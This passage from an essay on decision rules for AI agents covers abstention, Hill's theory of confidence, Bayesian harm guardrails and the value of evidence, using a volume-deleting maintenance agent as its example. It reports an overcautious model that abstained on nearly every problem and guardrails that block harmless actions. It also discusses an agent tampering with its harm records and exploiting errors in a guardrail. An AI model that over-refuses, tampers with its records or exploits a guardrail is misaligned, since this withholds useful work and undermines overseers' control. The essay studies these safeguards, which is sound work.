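| Llama 3 8B | 96% → 45% | 68% → 52% |

GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and gave 81% of those it would have got right, so its abstentions weren't random. A simpler instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had a much less predictable effect. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and Llama answered 0.2%.

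The models still didn't follow the 0.7 threshold. A model that answered only when it had at least a 70% chance of being right would get at most 30% of its answers wrong, and all three got more than that wrong. GPT-5 mini's answers earned an average of 0.645 − 0.355 = 0.29 points, less than the 0.4 for abstaining. Under the prompt's payoffs, all three models would have scored higher by saying "I don't know" to every question.

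Each part of the prompt seems to help. Without the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions, and 43% of its answers were wrong. Without the principles, it answered 68%, and 42% of its answers were wrong. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25% and withheld many more right answers. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set, the full prompt separated right answers from wrong ones better than the simpler versions did.

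But keeping the 56% of GPT-5 mini's answers with the highest stated confidence did slightly better than I-CALM, with 32% wrong instead of 36%. I-CALM did better than this method for the other two models, though by less than one percentage point for Gemini.

The extreme payoffs provide a separate check on RiskEval. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 raises the threshold for answering from 0.7 to about 0.994, but GPT-5 mini withheld almost the same share of its mistakes, 47% instead of 48%. When the reward for abstaining rose from 0.4 to 40, it withheld 78% of its mistakes. It still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right, although abstaining was now worth 40 times as much as a right answer. GPT-5 mini apparently reacted to the reward for abstaining without working out what the payoffs implied.

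### Training the model or training a selector

Developers can also train models to abstain, but a common reward scheme fixes in advance how confident a model must be to answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that if a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0, answering is worthwhile whenever the model is right more than half the time. A model trained this way learns a threshold suited to cases where a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, which would be too low for deleting data without a backup.

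Training with a larger penalty for wrong answers can also teach a model to stop answering instead of teaching it which problems it can solve. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, was trained on GSM8K problems. Before training, about 70% of its answers were right. With a penalty that made answering worthwhile only at 90% accuracy or higher, the model ended up abstaining on at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had previously solved eight times out of eight. When the penalty required only 75% accuracy, the model kept answering, because training raised its accuracy past 75% within 40 steps.

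Another approach leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions. For a threshold *t*, a right answer scored 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t*, and an abstention 0, the same scale Wang and colleagues use.

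They trained the answering model with four variants of reinforcement learning. For the selector, they had the original model produce four answers to each of 2,000 training questions, then trained a copy of that model, with a small set of added weights, to tell right answers from wrong ones. They calibrated the selector on another 500 questions and, as a simpler comparison, calibrated the original model's own True-or-False confidence on the same questions. All the training and calibration questions came from TriviaQA, and NQ-Open is a different set of factual questions. The results below are averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

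| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answered | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answered | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with the threshold in its prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Original model's calibrated confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
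| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Never answering | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than the calibrated confidence did, and fewer of them were wrong. Most of the increase came at the 0.85 threshold, where the calibrated confidence showed answers to only two of 2,000 questions and the selector showed answers to about a fifth of them. The selector's AUROC was 0.852, compared with 0.779 for the original confidence. Rescaling the original confidence with the selector's training labels brought no gain, so the selector had learned more about which answers were right than rescaling could add.

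This is cleaner evidence than a lower error rate after ordinary abstention training. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) notes that such training can reduce errors by improving either the answers or the choice of which to withhold. The selector and the calibrated confidence judged the same answers, so the difference between them can only come from the choice of which to withhold.

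The reinforcement-learning results were inconclusive, with differences that changed direction between training runs. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only about 2 percentage points, whether or not the training reward had depended on the threshold. One difficulty, according to Terven and colleagues, is that the method learns by comparing the rewards for several responses to the same question. If every response is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount, so the comparison contains no information about the threshold. The model can learn when abstaining earns a higher reward only if at least one response is an abstention. The twelve reinforcement-learning runs took about 24 hours in total, while training the three selectors took under two hours.

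On NQ-Open, the selector did better than the calibrated confidence but worse than never answering. It showed fewer than one answer in ten, and 43% of those were wrong, although the thresholds should have kept errors below 35%. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right, because the automatic grader accepted only exact matches. A reviewer who checked 150 responses with help from ChatGPT found 40 correct ones that the grader had marked wrong. After these corrections, the selector kept its advantage on TriviaQA, but its estimated score on NQ-Open was still slightly below zero.

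The selector's 85% on TriviaQA evidently did not hold on NQ-Open, where Terven and colleagues deliberately left its calibration unchanged. They cite a study by Kamath and others in which a program that predicted a model's errors did better after seeing examples from outside its original subject area. Checked cases from a new company should help the maintenance agent in the same way.

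## Requiring stronger support when more is at stake

The action threshold gives two agents with the same credence the same answer, however different their evidence is. Under a theory from Brian Hill, who proposed the nested credal sets for the two urns, their answers can differ. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, he describes a doctor with two patients, each of whom has a 2/3 probability of a disease that calls for an invasive treatment. All the first patient's tests support that figure. The second patient's tests contradict one another, and 2/3 is only the doctor's best guess. Expected utility theory recommends the same treatment for both, but Hill thinks the doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second.

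### How the theory works

Each of Hill's nested sets stands for a level of confidence, and a person holds a judgement at that level if every probability assignment in the set agrees with it. Hill compares the sets to a scientific community, with a few leading scientists at the centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers. A judgement deserves much more confidence when the whole community shares it than when only the leading scientists do.

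A second element, the cautiousness coefficient, assigns one of these sets to each decision, with larger sets for higher stakes. This follows the maxim that the more a decision matters, the more confidence a belief needs in order to influence it.

The person then compares the options using only the chosen set. Hill's theory works with several decision rules, and he concentrates on two. The worst-case rule scores each option *f* by its lowest expected utility across the set *D*(*f*), and picks the option with the highest score:

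$$\text{score}(f) = \min_{p \in D(f)} EU_p(f)$$

The agreement rule prefers *f* to *g* only if every assignment in the set for that choice gives *f* the higher expected utility:

$$EU_p(f) > EU_p(g) \quad \text{for all } p \in D(f,g)$$

At a credence of 0.95, both maintenance agents should keep a volume that has no backup, because the threshold for deleting it is 0.99. But suppose 39 in 40 volumes on the list are unused. Each agent's evidence still multiplies the odds by 5, so the odds are now 195 to 1 and the credence is about 0.995. Deleting gains 1 if the volume is unused and loses 99 if it isn't, so the expected utility of deletion is 0.995 − 0.005 × 99 = 0.5, and both agents should delete the volume if they follow plain expected utility.

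Suppose the agent with only a name has high confidence in no range narrower than 0.9 to 0.999, while the agent with the logs and the owner's word can narrow it to 0.993 to 0.997. A backup reduces the loss from 99 to 1.

| Agent's evidence | Lowest credence | Worst case without a backup | Worst case with a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.9 | −9 | 0.8 |
| Logs and owner's word | 0.993 | 0.3 | 0.986 |

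Keeping the volume is worth 0, so without a backup the first agent keeps it and the second deletes it. With a backup, both agents delete it. The lower stakes would let the first agent use a smaller set, perhaps just 0.995, but it would delete the volume even with the wide range.

When there is no backup, the agreement rule does not settle whether the first agent should delete the volume. At a probability of 0.9, keeping the volume is better, while at 0.999 deleting it is better, with an expected utility of 0.9. The company would need a default for such cases, presumably to leave the data alone.

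In this simple choice, either rule allows deletion only if the *lowest* credence in the range is above the action threshold. That is easy to program, but finding the right range is much harder. Hill deliberately does not address how evidence should determine confidence. An agent could vary its assumptions about priors and naming habits and see how far its credence moves, but the resulting range can miss differences in the weight of evidence.

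Some published estimates already come with confidence levels. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) uses the IPCC's estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The panel has high confidence that the figure is likely between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely below 5°C. A government that required high confidence for a decision could rely on the first estimate but not the second.

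Hill's theory also separates what people believe from how cautious they are. In one example, Ann and Bob have the same beliefs about an urn that nobody has sampled, and each considers a $1 billion bet on black. Ann uses every probability from 0 to 1, while Bob is willing to rely on a less secure belief that the probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. With only one credal set, nobody could tell whether Bob's narrower range came from better information or less caution. Hill wants experts to supply the nested sets and policymakers to decide how much confidence a decision needs. Similarly, an agent could report its ranges and let the company decide how secure a belief must be before the agent deletes anything.

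### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise credences. His argument threatens Hill's theory because Hill's agent uses a range whenever the stakes are high enough. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who will be offered two bets on rain, one straight after the other:

| Bet | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| A | −$10 | +$15 |
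| B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

The person knows that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and will learn nothing about the weather between them. Anyone with a precise credence will accept at least one bet, because A is attractive when the probability of rain is below 0.6 and B when it is above 0.4. But if the credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the worst-case expected value is −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B. A person who judges each bet separately by its worst case refuses both and gives up the guaranteed $5 from accepting both.

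Elga considers several repairs. The person could use the midpoint of the range, 0.45, but would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. It is odd for evidence too vague to support a precise credence to fix a precise price. Another repair is to let refusing A narrow the range to 0.6–0.8, which would make B attractive. On that view, putting on a rain poncho could also make someone more confident of rain, although it tells them nothing about the weather. Finally, the person could refuse A while planning to accept B. Elga replies that B has the same possible payoffs whether or not the person has refused A, so someone who cares only about money has no new reason to accept it.

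Elga concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that the worst-case rule escapes this argument if the person foresees their own choices. After accepting A, they would also accept B, because that guarantees $5 and refusing B leaves a worst case of −$5. After refusing A, they would refuse B too and end with nothing. Foreseeing this, they accept A and then B. Elga adds that the rule has another awkward consequence, since it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

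Foresight doesn't solve the problem for the agreement rule in the same way, because even after the person accepts A, adding B is better given some probabilities in the range but not others. But accepting both bets is better than refusing both given any probability in the range, so the person can avoid the mistake by choosing a whole plan and following it. Elga objected that a perfectly rational person might have no reason to stick to the plan, but a developer can program an agent to do so. Elga also accepts that his argument doesn't count against rules meant for less than ideal agents, which surely include any agent a company can build.

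Other philosophers reject the argument even for ideal agents. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, replies to a related family of arguments, which assume that a person making plans expects exactly the information the theorist has in mind. An investor waiting for the results of a drug trial, for instance, may not know how much the company will disclose. This reply doesn't directly answer Elga, since no information arrives between his bets. Hill also argues more generally that difficulties with sequences of choices may be acceptable in a theory that handles severe uncertainty better.

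### Splitting up a large risk

Unlike ordinary credal sets, Hill's theory lets the price someone will pay per dollar of potential payout depend on the size of the bet. Hill describes an urn of 100 black and white balls, at least ten of them black, from which someone has drawn one black ball and one white. This person might pay no more than $1 million for a bet that pays $10 million if the next ball is black, but much more than ten cents for a bet that pays $1. Hill sees nothing irrational in this, because it makes sense to rely on a shakier belief when less is at stake.

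However, it means an agent could refuse a large bet and then accept it in small pieces. Suppose the data from the earlier example is spread over 100 small volumes with similar names, and somebody needs either all of them or none. Deleting a volume gains 0.01 if nobody needs it and loses 0.99 if somebody does. If the agent treats each deletion as a minor decision and uses its best guess of 0.995 that nobody needs the data, each deletion has an expected utility of 0.005, so it deletes all 100. In total, it gains 1 if it is right and loses 99 if it is wrong, which is the same gamble it refused when the data was on one volume.

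This doesn't make the agent vulnerable to a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Hill shows that people who follow his theory can avoid such bets, even though their prices vary with the stakes. But the agent has still taken a risk its own rule was meant to prevent. The best remedy is probably to treat actions as a single decision if the same mistake would ruin them all. The maintenance agent would then add up the possible losses from every deletion that relies on the same guess about names. However, an agent with a long enough list would treat nearly everything as high-stakes.

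### Thin evidence without anything left to learn

A Bayesian can accept that the two maintenance agents differ but deny that the difference requires Hill's theory. The agent with only a name has a less resilient credence, so it has more to gain from reading the logs first. If it can't learn anything more before deciding, its thin evidence no longer matters, and it should delete the volume just as the other agent does. Hill replies that resilience concerns learning, whereas his doctor and urn examples concern choice. Both sides therefore agree that Bayesians give the weight of evidence no role in a final choice, but disagree about whether it should have one.

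The Bayesian case is easy to see if the agent can say how plausible each part of its range is. Suppose it gives a 96% probability to a hypothesis on which the volume is 99.9% likely to be unused, and 4% to one on which it is only 90% likely. Averaging these gives

$$0.96 \times 0.999 + 0.04 \times 0.9 \approx 0.995$$

The credence of 0.995 already reflects the pessimistic hypothesis. Under the worst-case rule, the agent acts on that hypothesis alone, even though it thinks the hypothesis is probably wrong. If the weights are right, an agent that kept such volumes would lose half a unit on average each time.

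Hill's theory is more appealing when nobody can justify those weights. Some economists compromise by keeping the weights but penalizing options whose expected utility varies a lot between hypotheses. Hill objects that anyone who can assign precise weights can also multiply them by the probabilities under each hypothesis, and so should treat a 20% chance of a 50% chance of a prize as a 10% chance of the prize.

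Critics of the worst-case rule also say it is too cautious. With a fixed credal set, someone who knows nothing about an urn must assume the worst whether they are betting $1 or $1 billion. Hill avoids this by using smaller sets for smaller stakes, but his theory could still stop an agent from doing anything important.

Whether it does depends partly on how much the agent would lose by doing nothing. If the disk is about to crash, with a loss of 20 units, and only deleting the volume would prevent it, keeping the volume scores −20. Deleting it scores −9 at worst, even for the agent with only a name, so both of Hill's rules recommend deletion. An agent that automatically valued inaction at 0 would let the disk crash.

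### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) have proposed a different way to give pessimistic hypotheses more influence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* describes a guardrail, a program that would check each action an agent proposes and block it if the probability of harm were too high. However, this probability depends on which theory of the world is true.

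They imagine a committee whose members have different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of harm, the other members' estimates may pull the average below the correct one. If it uses the highest estimate, it can't understate the risk. Theories are rarely all equally plausible, though, so the guardrail also considers each theory's posterior probability.

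The simpler version assumes that each observation is an independent draw from the same process. For a proposed action *x* and data *D*, the guardrail finds the theory with the largest product

$$P(\text{theory} \mid D) \times P(\text{harm} \mid x, \text{theory})$$

and uses that theory's probability of harm. In the volume example, the optimistic hypothesis scores 0.96 × 0.001 = 0.00096 and the pessimistic one scores 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004. The guardrail therefore puts the risk at 10%, whereas averaging would put it at 0.5%. If the company allowed risks of up to 1%, the guardrail would block the deletion and the average would permit it.

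Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than this estimate. But the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are seldom independent, since its actions affect what it observes next.

The other version drops the independence assumption. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives. In the example, the pessimistic hypothesis has a probability of 0.04 and the combined probability is 1, so the guardrail keeps it if α is 0.03 and drops it if α is 0.05.

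The guarantee works because data from the true theory are unlikely to make that theory look very implausible. For any δ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. With δ = 0.05, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that it never falls below a twentieth of its prior. If

$$\alpha < \delta \times P(\text{true theory})$$

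where *P* is the prior, the true theory then always stays on the list. The highest estimate on the list is therefore at least as high as the true probability of harm.

Lowering α can add theories to the list but never removes any, so different values of α produce nested sets like Hill's. A developer could combine the two approaches by using a lower α for actions with higher stakes. The sets would then come from the agent's evidence and prior, whereas Hill's theory leaves their source open.

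### What the bound assumes

The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those the guardrail considers and has a prior above zero. It doesn't apply if another team uses the volume in a way that none of the agent's hypotheses allows for. Even if the true theory is included, nobody knows its prior, so nobody can be sure that α is low enough.

The required α may also be tiny. One prior common in theoretical work gives a theory that takes *n* bits to write down a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A theory that takes only 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million, so with δ = 0.05, α would have to be below about one in 20 million. The guardrail would then have to include very implausible theories, some of which will probably predict harm from almost any action.

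Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The agent didn't know which of 1,024 possible settings determined the average reward from each arm, and it learned from the rewards it received. If a reward exceeded a certain limit, the machine exploded and the round ended. The researchers ran 10,000 rounds of up to 25 turns with each guardrail.

With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. With α close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over all the settings, doing better in some cases and worse in others. However, the test favoured averaging because the agent's prior matched the way the experimenters chose the settings. Pessimism should help most when the prior is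 wrong, which this experiment didn't test.

It did show that a risk limit for single actions can be too generous for a whole task. Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action. If an agent took a 10% risk on each of 25 turns, the chance of at least one explosion would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A guardrail, like Hill's theory, has to account for how small risks add up.

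Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, no amount of data can distinguish the theory that harm is what actually happens from the theory that harm is what the system records. A low enough α keeps both theories on the list. If tampering is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail could block the first attempt at it.

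They list several problems to solve before the method can be used in practice. Calculating the posterior and searching for pessimistic theories could take too much computation, and it isn't clear how to turn a written description of harm into something with a probability. A neural network that approximated these calculations would make mistakes, and the agent might learn to exploit them.

### Later proposals

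*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that also allows for doubt about what a safety rule means. It would use "Scientist AI", a planned system that makes predictions but doesn't pursue goals, to estimate the probability that another system's action breaks the rule under at least one plausible interpretation. For example, if a company told its maintenance agent not to delete customer data, the guardrail might block the deletion of a test copy because "customer data" could include copies. This protects against a convenient misreading of the rule, but the more interpretations count as plausible, the more harmless actions the guardrail will block.

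*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) compares the risk of making a prediction with the risk of abstaining, so it doesn't assume that abstaining is safe. Its guardrail withholds a prediction if making it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount more than abstaining would. But log-odds can rank risks differently from expected utility. Raising the probability of harm from 2% to 3% increases the log-odds by about 0.4, while raising it from 0.01% to 1.01% increases them by about 4.6. If the harm is equally bad in both cases, the expected loss rises by the same amount.

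Both proposals need good probabilities. According to Potash, the Scientist AI researchers expect that its direct predictions may be incoherent, and they suggest averaging over possible explanations partly to correct this. Their training method also penalizes inconsistency. The models in Potash's experiment didn't have this training, and several gave persistently inconsistent answers, so a developer couldn't simply use one of them as the guardrail's predictor.

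Bengio and colleagues suggested that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might keep a guardrail from being too cautious. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a design in which the agent can hand control to a mentor, and proves that safety requires only a limited number of these handovers. Such an agent wouldn't have to choose between a risky action and doing nothing. But one of the main guarantees depends on how much prior weight the agent gives to the true environment.

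## When new evidence should change a decision

An agent that is not yet sure enough to delete a volume can often find out more. When it gets new evidence, it has to judge how far the evidence should move its credence, whether its new credence crosses the threshold for acting, and whether to look for still more evidence before deciding. It can get one of these judgments right and the others wrong.

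### What one log is worth

The agent that knows only the volume's name and has no backup has a credence of 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1) that the volume is unused. This is below the action threshold of 99 to 1. As before, deleting now is worth −4 and keeping the volume is worth 0. The agent can also open a log of recent reads. If the volume is unused, the log will certainly show none. If somebody uses it, there is still a 10% chance that the log shows none, because they may not have needed the data lately.

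A log with no reads has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.1 = 10, so by Bayes' rule it raises the odds that the volume is unused to 190 to 1, a credence of about 0.995. That is above the threshold, and deleting the volume now has an expected utility of about 0.476. A single recent read would show that the volume is in use, so the agent should keep it.

Before it opens the log, the agent doesn't know which of these it will find, but it can work out the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. The probability of finding no reads is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.955. In that case the agent will delete the volume, and otherwise it will keep it, so the expected utility of looking first is

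$$0.955 \times 0.476 + 0.045 \times 0 \approx 0.455$$

Without the log, the agent's best choice is to keep the volume, which is worth 0. Opening the log is therefore worth 0.455, and the agent should do it if the drawbacks come to less than that. With a backup, the log would change the agent's credence just as much but be worth only 0.045, because a wrong deletion would do much less harm.

Some checks are worth running only in combination. If an unused volume always passes a check and a used one passes one time in three, a pass raises the odds that the volume is unused only to 57 to 1. The agent keeps the volume whatever the result, so the check alone is worth nothing. Passing two independent checks of this kind would raise the odds to 171 to 1. An agent that considered the checks one at a time would skip both, even though together they are worth 0.40.

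An agent may still have reason to keep checking after it crosses the threshold. At odds of 190 to 1, another independent check as good as the log is worth 0.466, slightly more than the log was, because the agent now intends to delete the volume and the check could stop a mistake. A third such check would be worth only 0.047. If an agent can estimate the losses involved, this calculation provides the stopping principle that Keynes couldn't find: stop when no further check, or combination of checks, is worth the time and effort it takes.

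Information is usually worth more when a credence is less resilient (EA Forum, *Value of information*). Even if two agents are both 95% sure, the log is worth 0.455 to the one that hasn't opened it and nothing to the one that has.

### Counting one source twice

Suppose the agent finds a copy of the same log in a second folder. Since the original shows no reads, the copy would show none whether or not somebody uses the volume. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 190 to 1. Multiplying by 10 again would wrongly give 1,900 to 1.

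The mistake wouldn't change the decision here, but it easily could in another case. Suppose a colleague writes that nobody uses the volume, and this message is three times as likely if the volume is unused as if it is in use. The odds that it is unused rise from 19:1 to 57:1, so the agent should keep it. If another colleague forwards the message and the agent counts it again, the agent calculates odds of 171:1 and deletes the volume, even though the expected value of deleting it at the correct odds is about −0.72.

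Few sources are either exact copies of each other or fully independent. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) compares buying the same newspaper twice with buying two newspapers that based their stories on one wire report. The two different newspapers provide a little more evidence than two copies of the same one, but less than two separate investigations would.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested how well language models handle these intermediate cases. The models estimated the probability of a hidden yes-or-no fact from six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the correlation between one source's reports from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies). They told the models how the reports were generated, so every question had an exact answer.

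The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source should count as, and how many Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as.

| Correlation between a source's reports | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Haiku treated three copies almost as three separate reports. Starting from even odds, three copies should raise the credence to 0.65, but Haiku's weight would raise it to about 0.86. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right at both intermediate levels. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the prior, with weights of 0.67 and 0.78 at those levels. Opus and Sol could reason before they answered, whereas Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning turned off, so the settings may explain the gap as much as the models do.

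Shao and colleagues found that a common remedy, telling a model to count each source once, can do harm. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly and discarded good evidence, which raised their average squared error by 0.044. Haiku's error rose by 0.030 with independent reports and fell by 0.030 with copies. Telling an agent how its sources are related would be better, but in practice nobody may know. An agent that finds two documents in agreement first has to work out whether one copied the other, and the experiment didn't test whether models can do this.

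### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. A horse may have one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything else known about the race. If a probability is just a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, as Keynes thought, both figures are correct. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer by proving that an agent who maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing, and expects to do better if the evidence might change its choice.

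Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and its forerunners. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. The main step is easy to see with the log:

| | No reads (probability 0.955) | Reads (probability 0.045) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.476 | −99 | −4 |
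| Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that decides now has to choose one row for both columns, so it gets the best of the averages, which is 0. An agent that looks first can choose the better row in each column, so it gets the average of the bests, which is 0.455. In general, where *A* is an act and *E* a possible finding,

$$\max_A \sum_E P(E)\,EU(A \mid E) \;\le\; \sum_E P(E)\,\max_A EU(A \mid E)$$

The left side is the value of deciding now, and the right side is the value of looking first. The right side can't be smaller, because an agent that looks can still make the choice it would have made without looking.

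Good also applied the theorem to evidence that an agent already has. He treated this evidence as a record, and consulting the record as an observation. An agent with ninety days of logs in its files should therefore read them before it acts, as long as reading them takes practically no time or resources.

The theorem concerns expected outcomes, so new evidence can still lead an agent to a worse decision in a particular case. For example, a stray process that the agent's model left out might read an unused volume once, and the agent would then keep a volume it should have deleted. The theorem also assumes that looking has no downside, but opening a log takes time and computing, and asking an owner interrupts their work. Delay can do more harm than either. If the disk will crash in ten minutes and the log takes an hour to arrive, the agent has to decide without it.

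Evidence isn't free in the required sense if getting it changes what the acts are worth. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, borrows the example of a crime novel, which readers enjoy less if they look up the villain first. He also describes a psychologist who works out which of two boxes a person would pick with no evidence, and puts a dollar in that box. Someone else then offers the person a note that is 90% likely to name the right box. The person would get the dollar by ignoring the note, but anyone who reads it will follow it and get 90 cents on average. An agent could face a similar problem if people rely on what it would normally do, or if inspecting a volume starts a program that writes to that volume. Such cases are probably rare when an agent only reads a log.

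### When learning widens the range

Good's proof also requires precise credences. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show how it fails for credal sets. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the mixture in each urn is unknown. A fair coin selects an urn, somebody draws a marble from it, and a bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Any black marbles missing from one urn are in the other, so the probability of black is exactly 1/2 and the bet has an expected value of 1.

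Now suppose the person can learn which urn the coin selected. Whichever urn it is, nobody knows what is in it, so the probability of black becomes a range from 0 to 1, an effect called dilation. The bet's worst case is now −1, so a person who follows the worst-case rule will refuse it. Someone who foresees this would pay up to 1 to avoid finding out which urn it is. Elga was referring to this when he said that the worst-case rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) also point out the conflict with Good's result in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*.

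Dilation could affect the maintenance agent too. Suppose two departments own equal numbers of volumes, 99.2% of all the volumes are unused, and the agent doesn't know how the volumes in use are split between the departments. Deleting a randomly chosen volume is worth 0.992 − 0.008 × 99 = 0.2. Once the agent learns which department owns the volume, the probability that it is unused could be anything from 98.4% to 100%. At 98.4%, deleting is worth −0.6, so under the worst-case rule the agent should now keep the volume. If the agent knew that both departments had the same share of unused volumes, learning the owner would not change the probability.

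Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which rejects an option only if another is better under every probability in the set. They prove that this rule never *requires* anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes allows them to. Another remedy is to fix a plan in advance, as with Elga's two bets. The plan "learn the department, then delete the volume either way" is worth 0.2, the same as deleting without learning, so an agent that keeps to its plan loses nothing by learning the department. The agent could also use that information to ask a better question, such as how many volumes the department still uses.

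Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, argues for a different way of updating imprecise beliefs, in which a surprised person should keep the beliefs they hold with more confidence and give up those they hold with less. In his example, someone believes that a coin is fair and that its bias won't change, and then sees 75 heads in 100 tosses. A fair coin would give exactly that number about once in five million sets of 100 tosses. A Bayesian who was certain of both beliefs would have to keep both. Under Hill's rule, someone more confident that the bias is constant gives up the belief that the coin is fair, while someone more confident that the coin is fair on the next toss concludes that the bias has changed.

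At each level of confidence, the rule takes the nested set described earlier, removes the probability assignments that made the evidence too unlikely, and updates the rest by Bayes' rule. If none are left at some level, the person keeps only the beliefs from the more confident levels. Removing extreme priors that predicted the evidence badly also reduces the problem of inertia, in which a credal set containing every prior can never narrow. Someone still has to choose the cut-offs for "too unlikely", which Hill compares to significance levels in statistics.

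### People and models that revise too little

The guarantee in Good's theorem doesn't hold for an agent that misjudges its evidence, as people often do. In an experiment that the psychologist Ward Edwards reported in 1968, one bag held 700 red and 300 blue chips, and another held 300 red and 700 blue. Somebody picked a bag and drew 12 chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight were red. Most people put the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag at about 0.7. The likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)⁸⁻⁴ ≈ 30, so the right answer is about 0.97. Psychologists call this tendency to revise too little *conservatism*.

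A single number λ can express how far someone's revision departs from Bayes' rule:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR^{\lambda}$$

*Fooling Yourself* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs, uses a rule of this kind. When λ is 1, people follow Bayes' rule. They underreact to evidence when it is smaller and overreact when it is larger. For Edwards's subjects, λ was about one quarter, so they revised their beliefs as if they had seen one more red chip than blue instead of four more.

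*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people who were learning how accurate an AI system was revised their estimates in the right direction, but only half as much as Bayes' rule requires. They would be slow to lose trust in a system that kept failing and to regain it in one that had improved. But in a 2019 study by Cao and others, people's final beliefs matched what their own priors and likelihoods implied, so this conservatism isn't universal.

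*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated that study with GPT-4o and Claude and reported a similar match. But the test was easy for the models, because 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite. An infinite ratio means that the evidence would be impossible if the claim were false, so anyone who accepts it should be certain of the claim without any careful weighing.

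In a harder test, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*) gave a model a line such as "I prefer reading social observers" and measured how much it changed the relative probability that the speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. They compared this with the change implied by the model's own likelihoods, measuring the prior, likelihood and posterior in separate runs. Over 6,460 cases, the two changes correlated at 0.66 for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and 0.74 for one with 8 billion. Larger models were generally more consistent with Bayes' rule.

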